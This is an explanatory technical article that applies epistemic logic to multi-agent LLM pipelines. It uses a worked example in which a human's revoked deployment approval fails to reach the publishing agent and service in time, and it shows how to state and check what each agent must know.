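# Specifying and verifying what each agent in a multi-agent AI pipeline must know

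## What it means for an agent in a pipeline to know something

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with who knows what, and who knows that somebody else knows it. In the 1980s computer scientists began to apply it to networks of communicating computers. Each computer can act only on the information that has reached it, but the success of their shared job depends on the whole network. Teams of AI agents pose the same problem. One agent plans, another tests code, another publishes it, and each works from its own record of the job. If a person withdraws an instruction halfway through, any agent that hasn't been told will keep following it.

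An LLM agent is a large language model running in a loop with ordinary software around it. At each step the model receives a stretch of text, called its context window, and writes more text. Some of what it writes is a tool call, a request in an agreed format (for example, to read a file or start a service) that the surrounding software carries out before adding the result to the context. Delegation means handing part of a job to another agent, often through a tool call. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides up the job. In the arrangement that *InconLens* (2026) describes as one of the most widely used, it also monitors the workers and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. A pipeline consists of the agents, tools and people that pass messages to complete one job.

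### Who had to know about build 7

One example is a pipeline that releases software. H is the person who owns the release, O is the orchestrator, T is an agent that runs tests, and P is an agent that publishes. S is the deployment service, an ordinary program that makes a build available to customers.

At 10:00 H approves the deployment of build 7 and sends the approval to O. O delegates the testing to T, and T's report that the build passed arrives at 10:15. At 10:16 O delegates the publishing to P, with a note that H has approved. At 10:20 P calls S, which queues the job for 10:30. At 10:24 H learns of a serious fault in build 7 and revokes the approval. O reads the revocation at 10:26 and forwards it to P. P reads it at 10:28 and sends S a request to cancel, which arrives at 10:31, a minute after build 7 went live.

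Nothing in this story malfunctioned. Word of the revocation would have helped if it had reached S by 10:30, either directly or through P early enough for the cancellation to arrive. O had received the original approval and knew of the revocation at 10:26, but that stopped nothing. P could not have known when it made its call at 10:20, because the approval had not yet been revoked.

S could have checked P's credential before it went ahead, but the credential was valid. A valid credential does not establish that an action is still authorized, because the grant behind it may no longer exist or another agent may already have used up what the grant allowed (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). Checking the build would not have helped either. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes almost the same accident, in which somebody revokes a deployment's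 only approval but the artifact and its target stay unchanged, so a version check passes and the service delivers the build.

Cases like this have occurred in deployed products, though the evidence is limited. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In twelve of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, as with build 7, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy tightened. The advisories don't show how often stale approvals get through.

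H also needs to know that the revocation has worked, which is surprisingly hard to learn. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample to the usual signs. A controller receives a successful response to its cancellation, revokes the token that started the work, and sees the local process exit. Meanwhile, a queue has already accepted a message from that process, and a remote worker can still turn the message into a lasting effect. All three observations are accurate, but they are also compatible with a history in which the work goes ahead. The formal account is based on this idea of the histories compatible with an observation.

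### Runs, local states and what an agent cannot tell apart

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, identify a system with the set R of all its possible runs, where a run is one complete history of the system. For the release pipeline, R contains the unlucky morning above, a run in which H never revokes, a run in which H revokes at 10:17, runs in which O's message to P goes missing, and many others. The designer's assumptions about the pipeline determine which runs are in R. If messages can get lost, R includes runs in which that happens. If O never invents an approval, R contains no run in which it does.

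A point (r, t) is a run r at a time t. At every point each agent has a local state, which is everything available to it at that moment: for an LLM agent its context window, its memory and its clock. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. Add a rule that settles which basic facts are true at each point ("H has revoked", "S has deployed build 7") and the result is what the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, calls an interpreted system. Knowledge then needs one more line. For an agent i and a fact φ:

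**K_i φ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every point of R that agent i cannot distinguish from (r, t).**

At 10:18, P has O's note in its context. P knows that H approved build 7 at 10:00, because H gave that approval in every run where the note is in P's context. But P does not know that the approval is still live. R also contains a run in which H revokes the approval at 10:17 and the message is still in transit at 10:18. P's local state at 10:18 is identical in that run and the actual one, but the approval is live only in the actual run.

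Even if H never revokes the approval of build 7, P does not know that the approval is live. What P knows depends on what could have happened without changing its local state, and a revocation still in transit would not have changed it. Taken literally, the rule "publish only if you know that the approval is live" would never let P publish anything in a pipeline where H may revoke at any moment and news of a revocation takes time to arrive.

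What an agent knows also depends on how the other agents behave. Suppose T receives a request to test build 7 that doesn't mention H. If O's program sends builds for testing only after H approves them, then H approved the build in every run in which T has that request, so T knows of the approval. If a developer changes O to send unapproved builds as well, T can have the same request and the same context window in a run in which H did not approve, so T no longer knows whether H approved.

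In current products, agents have separate local states. Anthropic's guide to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start, explains that a subagent ordinarily begins with a fresh context window. The main agent passes it only the text of the request, so that text must include any decision the subagent needs. The main agent gets back only the subagent's final message. By default, the subagent runs in the background while the main agent continues. If H's revocation reaches the main agent while the subagent is running, the subagent's local state stays as it was until somebody sends it a message. The guide also describes a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far, but a copy made at 10:16 contains nothing from 10:24. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to delegate to a specialist. The main agent can hand off the conversation, possibly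 with a filtered version of the history, or it can call the specialist as a tool and stay responsible for the answer. Each method gives the specialist a different local state, and therefore different knowledge.

### From one agent to a group

Safety in a pipeline usually concerns several agents at once, and "the group knows" can mean quite different things. Halpern and Moses define these notions, among others, for a group G and a fact φ:

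- **Everyone knows, E.** Each member of G knows φ. Applying E twice gives E²: everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- **Common knowledge, C.** E φ, E² φ, E³ φ and so on all hold, without end.
- **Distributed knowledge, D.** φ holds at every point that agrees with the actual one on the local states of all the members of G together. This is what the group would know if its members pooled their local states.

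Distributed knowledge is the least familiar of these. Suppose, as before, that O also sends out unapproved builds. At 10:14, T has finished its tests but O has not yet received the report. O knows that H has approved build 7, and T knows that the build has passed, but neither knows that both are true. O and T have distributed knowledge that both are true because this follows from their combined local states.

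The table below follows one fact, "H has revoked the approval", on the unlucky morning. The group is O and P, and we assume that messages may be slow or get lost.

| Does this hold of "H has revoked the approval"? | 10:25, after H revokes | 10:27, after O reads the message | 10:29, after P reads it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| K: O knows it | no | yes | yes |
| K: P knows it | no | no | yes |
| K: S knows it | no | no | no |
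| D: O and P know it between them | no | yes | yes |
| E: O and P each know it | no | no | yes |
| C: it is common knowledge between O and P | no | no | no |

At 10:25 even pooling the two local states would not help, because neither contains the revocation. *InconLens* attributes a global view of task progress to a central orchestrator. That is a fair description of the role, but at 10:25 O's view is a minute out of date and O cannot tell. From 10:27 the group has the information, but the agent that needs it does not. At 10:29 both agents have it. The row for S, the component that puts the build live, never changes.

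There is no common knowledge at 10:29, even though both agents have read the news. O sent a message to P and has had no reply, so O cannot rule out a run in which the message got lost. In that run P has heard nothing, so P cannot rule out a run in which H never revoked. Two steps, one between points O cannot distinguish and one between points P cannot distinguish, therefore lead from the actual point to one where the fact is false. Halpern and Moses show that this pattern is general. If we join two points of the system whenever some member of the group cannot tell them apart, then E φ holds at a point if φ is true at every point one step away, E² φ if φ is true at every point two steps away, and C φ if φ is true at every point reachable in any finite number of steps.

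The difference matters when one agent's next action depends on what another agent knows. Suppose O wants to release build 8 into the slot where build 7 was going. That is safe only if P has stopped trying to publish build 7, so O needs to know that P knows of the revocation, and the "yes" in the row for E does not guarantee that O knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an everyday example in which every student arrives in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge.

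Agents in a pipeline have trouble gaining common knowledge the way the classroom did. An acknowledgement from P would give O the knowledge it lacked, but P would not know whether the acknowledgement had arrived. When messages may get lost, no number of further acknowledgements can produce common knowledge, a result that goes back to a puzzle about two generals called the coordinated attack problem. The agents do have common knowledge, but only of facts that hold regardless of the messages. For example, if S never deploys an unsubmitted build in any run, that fact is common knowledge among all the agents from the start.

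Common knowledge is the strongest of these notions. It implies every level of E, each level of E implies the one below it, E implies D, and D implies that the fact is true. Halpern and Moses note that these notions of group knowledge become equivalent if the members share one memory and their knowledge rests on its contents. A shared log would therefore solve the problem of build 7 if each agent's local state consisted only of what it reads in the log. But an LLM agent that reads the log and then works for four minutes has a local state of its own, and the log can change in the meantime.

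### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Everything so far comes from comparing local states across runs, without asking P anything. Halpern and Moses ascribe knowledge to processors, and they are explicit that a processor may be unaware of what it knows and need not have computed anything to know it. In this sense, K_P φ means that P's information rules out every case in which φ is false. It does not imply that P has noticed φ, believes it or would mention it if asked.

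Some consequences of the definition seem strange if one forgets this. An agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, so an agent with a very large number in its context knows the number's prime factors, whether or not any computer could find them. It also knows what it does not know. At 10:25 P does not know of the revocation, so by the rules of the logic (called S5) P knows that it does not know. A real model asked at 10:25 whether the approval is still live might well answer yes. That false belief is compatible with the formal account, but it is not knowledge, which in this sense is always true because the actual point is always among those the agent cannot rule out.

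This notion of knowledge is very useful for showing that something cannot work, even though it is far from ordinary psychology. An agent's behaviour can depend only on its local state. If P's local state is the same in the run where H revoked and in the run where H did not, P will behave the same way in both, or with the same probabilities if its model picks words at random. Neither a better prompt nor a more capable model changes this. The only remedy is to get different information to P or to move the decision elsewhere.

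An agent that knows something in this sense may still fail to act on it. At 10:29 P knows of the revocation because the message is in its context, but a language model can overlook or misread what is in its context, so whether P acts on the message has to be tested by experiment. Halpern and Moses were aware of this kind of limit. They mention definitions suited to other purposes, such as one on which a processor knows only what its database explicitly contains, and they remark that knowledge meant to track what a processor can do has to take its computing power into account.

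### Where the idea came from, and why it has returned

Halpern and Moses take their possible-worlds account of knowledge from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, and treat the points of a system as the possible worlds. They credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with suggesting particular versions of their definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the separate history of common knowledge from David Hume's remarks on convention to the first full philosophical analysis, by David Lewis in 1969, and to the economist Robert Aumann in 1976.

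Halpern and Moses first presented their framework in 1984. Moses (1986), in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, explains what it was for. Designers of network protocols already talked about knowledge all the time: once the sender gets the acknowledgement it knows that the packet has arrived, so it can throw away its copy. Then they wrote proofs that avoided the word, and the reasoning that had guided the design disappeared into combinatorics. Moses wanted the informal argument and the proof to be the same argument. (The thesis calls distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge", a name that older papers share.)

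The case for applying this work to language-model agents draws heavily on a position paper, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). It argues that builders of LLM agent systems have borrowed the vocabulary of multi-agent research and ignored its content. It criticises the agents' social abilities, the design of their environments, the way they coordinate and loose claims of emergent behaviour. Two of its complaints bear directly on build 7. The first is that language models tend to merge all the information they have, without separating what they know from what they know other agents know, so an orchestrator may lose track of who did what. The second is that few works deal with agents acting asynchronously, which matters here because a revocation can arrive while other agents are busy. The paper found only 22 works that explicitly modelled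 or discussed asynchrony, in a literature where one list alone has more than 1,400 papers.

The paper dates from May 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it describes as weak at reasoning about other minds. It also notes the obvious objection that a simple orchestrator with a fixed workflow is enough to coordinate complex systems. Build 7 suggests an answer to both points. It has a simple orchestrator and a fixed workflow, and it would have gone wrong however capable its agents were, because the problem was which information had reached which agent. This diagnosis differs somewhat from that of the paper, whose main remedy for the social gap is to train models to cooperate and compete. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) proposes extending the classical theory in another direction, to cover how a model's training and its social setting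 combine to produce group behaviour.

Other papers use epistemic logic directly. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, read the position paper as identifying a lack of "explicit representations of social knowledge". In their design, a language model proposes an action and a symbolic guard permits it only if a stated condition about knowledge holds in an exact record of the system's state. For instance, the guard might allow one agent to call another only if the caller does not yet know the other's secret, and so refuse the same call the second time. They prove theorems about a simplified world of pairwise calls and report no implementation. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines K, E, C and D for agents and derives what a group can know from how its members are connected. Each round of feedback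 moves the group toward common knowledge, though the group cannot fully reach it if messages can get lost. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, propose an experiment on how LLM agents might come close to common knowledge while coordinating over a key and a door.

*Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment with a test similar to K. Three agents built on different models read the same security advisory and fill in a form, which records a conflict where they disagree. A gate then checks every way of filling in the unresolved fields and acts only if the policy prescribes the same action for all of them. In one case, two agents marked a field "confirmed" and the third marked it "unknown". A majority vote would have triggered an immediate patch, but the gate found that three different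 actions were still possible and correctly abstained. Over 36 recorded cases, the gate never acted in the 12 where it should have held back, and it acted in 17 of the 24 that called for action. Majority voting acted wrongly once and covered 20 of the 24. The gate therefore avoided one error but missed three more actions than voting did, which is a small result from a small test. The possibilities here are also ways to complete a form, so this kind of gate would pass build 7 if the form still had H's approval on it.

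## Describing what each agent can see and remember

The definition of knowledge requires a set R of possible runs and a local state for each agent at every point. Someone has to write both down for a real pipeline, and a proof about the wrong set of runs does not verify that pipeline. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, lists inaccurate formal models among the weaknesses of current efforts to verify agents' plans.

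### From a pipeline to its runs

The first step is to list the components. In this kind of model, an agent is anything whose actions depend on information, so the release pipeline's agents are not only its language models. They also include H, who is a person, and S, the pipeline's sink, the component that makes an action take lasting effect. Suppose the company also runs an approval service, A, a database where H records every approval and revocation as H makes it. A model that omits A cannot express that at 10:25 one component already held the news that O and P lacked.

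The next step is to decide what each component observes.

| Component | Observes | Does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| H, the release owner | its own decisions, messages from O | whether O and P have read its messages |
| A, the approval service | the current entry for each build, requests to read it | what the readers do with the answer |
| O, the orchestrator | messages from H, T and P | messages still on their way to it |
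| T, the tester | O's request, the test results | H's decisions |
| P, the publisher | O's messages, replies from S | H's decisions, A's entries |
| S, the sink | its queue, credentials, its clock | H's decisions, A's entries |

The environment's state includes everything relevant that belongs to no component. In *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi give undelivered messages as an example. H's revocation was part of the environment's state from 10:24 until O read it at 10:26.

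Each channel then needs its own assumptions about whether it can lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) gives every ordered pair of agents its own first-in, first-out channel. Messages from O reach P in the order O sent them, but a message from O and one from T can arrive in either order. An agent can learn from the order of messages. Suppose O forwards every revocation as soon as it reads it, and P has received a status message that O sent at 10:20 but no revocation. If the channel loses nothing and keeps messages in order, P knows that O had read no revocation by 10:20. P does not know this if messages can overtake each other.

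Halpern and colleagues call a system synchronous if every agent's local state includes the reading of a shared clock, so that an agent never confuses two points at different times. A language model has no clock unless the software around it writes the time into the context. Even with an accurate clock, P can conclude nothing from silence unless there is a limit on how long news takes to arrive. If news of a revocation always reaches P within five minutes, and P has heard nothing by 10:20, then P knows that H had not revoked before 10:15.

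The model can also include faults. A component may crash, restart with an old copy of its state or, in the worst case, send anything to anyone, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) applies the method to protocols whose participants can fail in this way. Faulty agents reduce what the others know, just as T knew less once O could send it unapproved builds.

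Initial states and a program for each component complete the description. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) explains how to write such a description for MCK, an epistemic model checker from the University of New South Wales. (An epistemic model checker explores every state of a finite model to decide whether statements about knowledge and time hold in it.) The user lists the environment's variables, the agents, the variables each agent can access and which of those it observes, a condition on the initial states, and a program for each agent. Executing the programs from every initial state generates R, so nobody has to write out the runs by hand.

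### How much of the past a local state keeps

A view is the rule that turns an agent's sequence of observations into its local state. Write o_i(m) for what agent i observes at time m. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, work with three standard views:

- **Current observation only.** The local state at time m is o_i(m).
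- **Observation plus clock.** The local state is the pair (m, o_i(m)).
- **Perfect recall.** The local state is the whole sequence o_i(0), o_i(1), …, o_i(m).

Suppose P observes only its newest message. At 10:28 that message is the revocation, so P knows of it under all three views. At 10:35 the newest message is a routine status report, which P could also have received at that time in a run without a revocation. P therefore no longer knows from its current observation that H has revoked, with or without the clock, but with perfect recall it still does.

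An agent with perfect recall keeps its knowledge of every stable fact, one that stays true once it is true, such as "H has revoked the approval". Suppose P knows such a fact φ at 10:28 in run r, and take any point (r′, t′) that P cannot distinguish from (r, 10:35). Halpern and colleagues show that under perfect recall r′ must contain a point, no later than t′, that P cannot distinguish from (r, 10:28). Because P knew φ at 10:28, φ holds at that earlier point, and because φ is stable, it still holds at (r′, t′). So φ holds at every point that P cannot distinguish from (r, 10:35), which means that P still knows φ at 10:35. The argument fails for "the approval is live", which can stop being true while P remembers everything.

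With this form of perfect recall, an agent can work out the time by counting its observations, as *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) points out. Huang and van der Meyden, in *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, also define an asynchronous version that merges consecutive repetitions of an observation. The sequence xxyyxxx becomes xyx, so an agent notices time passing only when its observation changes. This suits a language model, which does nothing between calls. However, if P checks for messages three times and gets the same empty reply each time, its transcript holds three replies but this view keeps only one. Numbering the replies keeps them distinct.

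Real agents often fall between these views. Perfect recall generally needs an unlimited number of local states, as Halpern and colleagues note, but a context window has a fixed size. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) studies agents that keep only their most recent observations. In its example, a train gives up its place in the queue for a tunnel after waiting three time steps. The number of observations the train keeps determines whether the checker finds that a train can wait that long and still enter the tunnel later. A train that keeps five observations can recall how long it has waited.

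If the components behave in the same way, a longer memory lets an agent tell more points apart, so it knows at least as many basic facts. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a related result for positive statements about what can happen and what agents can know. If such a statement holds with a short window, it also holds with a longer one and with perfect recall, provided that the basic facts in it are stable. A designer who shows that P knows of the revocation with a short memory can therefore rely on P knowing of it with a longer one. The reverse inference is invalid, and a designer can easily make it by assuming perfect recall and then deploying an agent whose context the software trims. For secrets, the safe assumption is perfect recall. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden use it for security questions because it captures the most that an agent could learn from what it observes. Richer views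 generally take more computation to check.

### Context windows, summaries and memory files

A language model keeps nothing between calls except the text that the software puts back into its context. In that sense, its local state is the current context window, and the view describes how the software assembles that window.

| How the software builds P's context | Closest view | What P can lose |
|---|---|---|
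| A fresh context containing only the request | current observation only | everything earlier |
| The same, with the time added | observation plus clock | everything earlier |
| The full transcript | perfect recall, asynchronous unless entries carry times | nothing until the window fills |
| The transcript without its oldest entries | bounded recall | anything older than the cut |
| A model-written summary and the recent turns | no standard view | anything the summary omits |
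| Any of these, with a memory file | the view above, plus steps that write and read the file | anything not saved or not read back |

The same product can appear in several rows. A developer using Anthropic's subagents can start a new subagent or resume an earlier one with its whole history. Two calls to P may therefore reach the same agent, with the first call still in its history, or two separate agents that share only a name.

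Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that trims a conversation once it passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The service replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders and keeps the three most recent. By default, it also keeps the calls that produced the results. If P receives its messages through a tool, the service may replace the revocation but keep the record of the 10:28 check, so P would know that it checked but not what it found. Developers can exempt chosen tools from clearing, and the tool that delivers revocations is an obvious one to exempt. The default in TanStack's *Compaction*, part of a software library for AI applications, is cruder because it drops the oldest messages altogether and leaves a short marker.

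Summaries are harder to model, because a language model chooses their contents. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains how to replace older turns with a summary while keeping recent ones word for word. Developers can also let the agent continue working while the service writes the summary. A revocation that arrives in the meantime is not in the summary, so the designer has to include the moment when the software swaps the summary in as part of the formal model, and show that the newer messages survive. OpenAI encrypts its equivalent and does not intend people to interpret it, so a designer cannot read it to check whether a revocation survived. Anthropic describes its client-side summarising feature as a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact state across many variables, and the status of an approval is that sort of detail.

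The timing is uncertain too. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts shortening the context by default when it reaches 90% of the window. That moment depends on how much text has accumulated, so a clock in the model can't predict it. The simplest solution is a model in which the context may shrink before any call.

### Records an agent could fetch but has not

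At 10:25 the approval service A holds the revocation, and P could look it up. Huang and van der Meyden describe an agent's local state as recording "all the information that it can access at that time", which doesn't settle whether A's entry belongs to P's local state.

Suppose the model counts the entry as part of what P can see. Then, in the model, P knows at 10:25 that H has revoked, although its context window is the same as in a run where H has not. A checker would accept a program in which P cancels the release at that instant, but the real P cannot do so because nothing in its context has changed. An unsafe pipeline can therefore pass the check.

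If the entry does not belong, fetching it is an action that takes time and returns a copy. If P had looked at 10:23, it would have learned that the approval was live at that time. H revoked the approval a minute later, but P's copy would still have read "live". Treating the fetch as an action exposes this gap between reading and acting, so it is the right choice for most safety questions. A useful test of whether an item belongs is whether the agent's next action can depend on it without a further step. If the software inserts A's entry into the context before every model call, the inserted copy passes the test, though it only reflects the entry at the moment of insertion.

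A designer can use the more generous choice to answer a different question, which is whether P and A together have the needed information. If A's local state is simply its table of entries, adding the table to P's local state gives P exactly the distributed knowledge of P and A, meaning what the two would know if they pooled their information.

External memory raises the same problem. Anthropic recommends clearing bulky tool results from the context when the agent can fetch them again. P can easily fetch an approval's status again, but has little reason to if its context no longer mentions any doubt. With Anthropic's context editing, the client application keeps the full history while the model receives the edited one. It is best to treat P's model and P's client as two agents, because the model forgets, while the client is an ordinary program with perfect recall that can search the history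 for revocations.

### A model call as a step that may return anything

A language model is the hardest component to describe, because nobody can write down what it will return for every possible context. Bollig and colleagues treat each model call, tool call or human decision as an opaque step. The designer fixes the type of the output, such as a plan and a yes-or-no flag, and allows every output of that type, each of which leads to a different run.

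Some guarantees hold whatever the models return. Bollig and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that agent programs generated by their method never deadlock, meaning the agents never get stuck waiting for each other. Their workflows can also ensure that a tool call comes after a human approval. The method cannot prove that a plan is good, that a tool's result is right or that the job succeeds. It also cannot prove that P will stop after reading a revocation if "publish anyway" is among the permitted outputs.

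The outcome of an opaque step is private until an agent sends it. Bollig and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin until it comes up tails, while a second agent must perform one step per round. No ordinary message reveals the result of the toss, so the second agent cannot know when to stop. Any correct implementation must therefore send the second agent an extra signal after each toss.

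Allowing every output also affects what agents know. Adding runs to R can only add points that an agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, so it can destroy knowledge of a basic fact but never create it. If, in the model that allows every output, P knows that H approved, then P also knows it in the real system, as long as the model covers what the real components can do. But P may lack this knowledge in the model only because the model includes outputs that never occur in practice.

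If O may write any text, its note gives P no knowledge that H approved, because in some run the note contains the words "H has approved" without an approval. Ordinary code can fix this by copying the approval from A into a separate field that O's model cannot alter. A genuine entry in that field gives P knowledge that H approved. Assuming that O may write any text also ignores probability, so an output that appears once in a million calls counts as much as one that appears every time.

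### The revocation before and after a summary

Suppose P is also due to release build 7 to a second group of customers at 11:00. P reads the revocation at 10:28, and by 10:45 its context is nearly full.

If the whole transcript still fits, P's local state at 11:00 includes the revocation message. If nobody can forge such a message, H has revoked in every run where P has that local state, so P knows at 11:00 that H has revoked.

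Suppose the software summarises P's context at 10:45. The summary reads: "H approved build 7 at 10:00. Tests passed. First release complete. Second release due at 11:00." Every sentence is true, but R also contains a run in which H never revoked the approval and P's context ended up with the same summary. If nothing else has arrived since, P's local state at 11:00 is the same in both runs, so P does not know that H has revoked the approval and has no basis for behaving differently.

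A summary that mentioned the revocation would have let P know about it only if the summariser never invents revocations. If the summariser may return any text, P could receive the same summary in a run where the revocation was invented. If the summariser may omit revocations but never invents them, P knows about any revocation the summary reports but is left in doubt when the summary reports none. P always knows whether a revocation had reached it by 10:45 only if the summariser neither omits nor invents revocations.

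No one has proved either of the stronger assumptions for a language model. Anthropic's default summary prompt instructs the model to include constraints and blockers, which should cover a revocation, but the model can still omit it, and agents have lost instructions from their contexts in practice. P's client has the complete history, so it can copy every revocation word for word into the new context after each summary. The message is then in P's local state at 11:00 even if the summary omits it, and the argument for the full transcript applies to this one fact.

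### Modelling errors and their symptoms

If real agents act on facts that they could not know under the model, the model may have omitted a side channel. For example, O and P may share a folder, and P reads about the revocation in O's notes. This omission is harmless if the requirement is that P must know, but it can produce a false proof if the requirement is that P must not know. Omitting a route to the sink is worse, because a proof that every release passes through P is worthless if T also holds a credential for S. Side channels are easy to overlook even in small protocols. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden analysed a scheme for anonymous broadcasting and found what they believed were previously unnoticed situations in which participants could detect collisions between messages.

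A clock can also be a side channel. Gammie and van der Meyden used MCK to test whether a robot's sensor reading captured everything the robot knew about whether it had reached its goal. The check failed because the robot moved so predictably that it could work out its position by counting observations. When they let the robot sometimes stay where it was, the check succeeded for all but one value. A model of AI agents can have the same problem, because agents in MCK move in lock-step, one action per step, while real model calls take irregular amounts of time. Adding idle steps or using the asynchronous view removes the unintended clock.

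If the designer assumes a reliable queue, O knows as soon as it sends the revocation that P will receive it. Deleting every acknowledgement from the model doesn't change this, which is a reason to question the assumption. Adding a run in which the message is lost shows which conclusions depend on the assumption.

The error is even easier to see when the model treats a shared log as seen by all agents, because an entry then becomes common knowledge as soon as someone writes it. The fix is to make reading the log a separate step for each agent.

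A formal description written by a language model still needs to be checked for these errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. An easy way to test any description, whoever wrote it, is to compare it with recorded incidents. The morning of build 7 should appear among the formal model's runs. If it does not, one of the assumptions has ruled out something that happened.

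## Turning a safety requirement into a statement about knowledge

Once the model's runs include the morning of build 7, the designer can begin to state what the pipeline must do. An obvious rule is that P may publish a build only while H's approval is live. This rule concerns an action and a fact about the world, not knowledge, but it still determines a good deal about what P must know.

### What an agent must know before it acts

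In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) calls the link between requirements and knowledge the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that the condition holds whenever it acts. One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it refuses Alice, even though she has plenty of money. The bank's rule is only about balances, but the machine has to refuse customers whose balances it can't see, because otherwise it would pay a customer without enough money in some possible run.

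To prove this, let ψ be the condition, here "H's approval of build 7 is live". Suppose P publishes at a point (r, t) without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, R contains a point (r′, t′) where P has the same local state but ψ is false. P's local state determines whether it publishes, so P also publishes at (r′, t′), which breaks the rule. A program that obeys the rule in every run therefore publishes only at points where P knows ψ. Publishing only at such points is also enough to obey the rule, because whatever P knows is true.

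P never knows that the approval is live while a revocation may be in transit, so leaving the word "know" out of its instructions doesn't help. The only way for P to obey "publish only while the approval is live" in every run is never to publish. P obeyed the rule on the actual morning because it made its call at 10:20, four minutes before H revoked. But the same program makes the same call in the run where H revokes at 10:17 and the message is still in transit, and there it breaks the rule.

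The proof assumes that an agent's local state determines whether it takes the action. Moses calls such an action conscious. The assumption holds for a deterministic program that gets to act at every time step, but not for a language model that picks its words at random and takes an irregular amount of time to answer. Moses notes that the theorem as stated does not cover nondeterministic or asynchronous agents, though variants of it do. For the release pipeline, the proof is easy to repair if R contains a run for every choice that P's program may make. One of those runs follows r′ up to t′ and then has P publish. Whether the approval is live at t′ depends only on what has happened by then, so P breaks the rule in that run.

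A second assumption is that the rule has no exceptions. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study rules that need to hold only with a given probability. They measure an agent's degree of belief in a condition as the condition's probability given the agent's local state. Under an independence condition that they expect to hold in most practical cases, the agent's average degree of belief when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. Suppose H accepts a pipeline in which the approval is live for 99.99% of P's publications. Then in at least 99% of them, the approval must be at least 99% likely to be live given P's local state.

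An average still allows blatant exceptions, however. In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob two messages asking him to act together with her, and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. She then acts regardless of Bob's reply. They act together 99% of the time, above the required 95%, but in 0.9% of cases Alice acts after learning from Bob's reply that he won't. Similarly, P could occasionally publish right after reading a revocation, and the pipeline would still meet its required percentage. A designer who settles for a percentage should forbid that case separately.

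*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that if some agents in an asynchronous system may behave arbitrarily, as compromised components can, no agent can ever know even that a simple event has happened. An agent cannot rule out that it is itself faulty and that its record of the event is false. *Communication Modalities* (2024) therefore describes belief as a weaker precondition for action. Roughly, an agent believes a fact in this sense if it knows that the fact holds provided that the agent itself is working correctly. In practice a designer will assume that certain components, such as the approval service A and the ordinary software around P's model, are sound, and what P knows then depends on that assumption.

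### Four requirements for the release pipeline

A knowledge-based specification states what agents must know, and when, without specifying which messages give them that knowledge. Bickford, Constable and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures*, observe that designers often think in these terms. In their example, a process should stop sending a bit once it knows that the receiver knows the bit. This instruction is a knowledge-based program because its condition is a test of knowledge. It leaves open whether the sender learns this from an acknowledgement or in some other way.

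Formulas for such requirements combine K and C with two symbols for time, □ for "at every moment of every run" and ◇ for "now or at some later moment". In the table, "live" and "revoked" refer to H's approval of build 7, "new" means that H has issued a new instruction, and G is the group of agents that must follow it.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| P publishes only if P knows that the approval is live | □(publish_P → K_P live) |
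| After a revocation, P eventually knows of it | □(revoked → ◇ K_P revoked) |
| O reports "stopped" only if O knows that P knows of the revocation | □(report_O → K_O K_P revoked) |
| All agents switch to a new instruction at the same moment, so each switches only when the instruction is common knowledge | □(switch_i → C_G new), for each agent i in G |

At 10:20 the approval was live, but P broke the publishing rule because it did not know this. The rule also does not cover S's deployment of the build, which is the step that matters to customers. Replacing P's call with S's deployment gives □(deploy_S → K_S live), and Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization puts the check at the moment of deployment.

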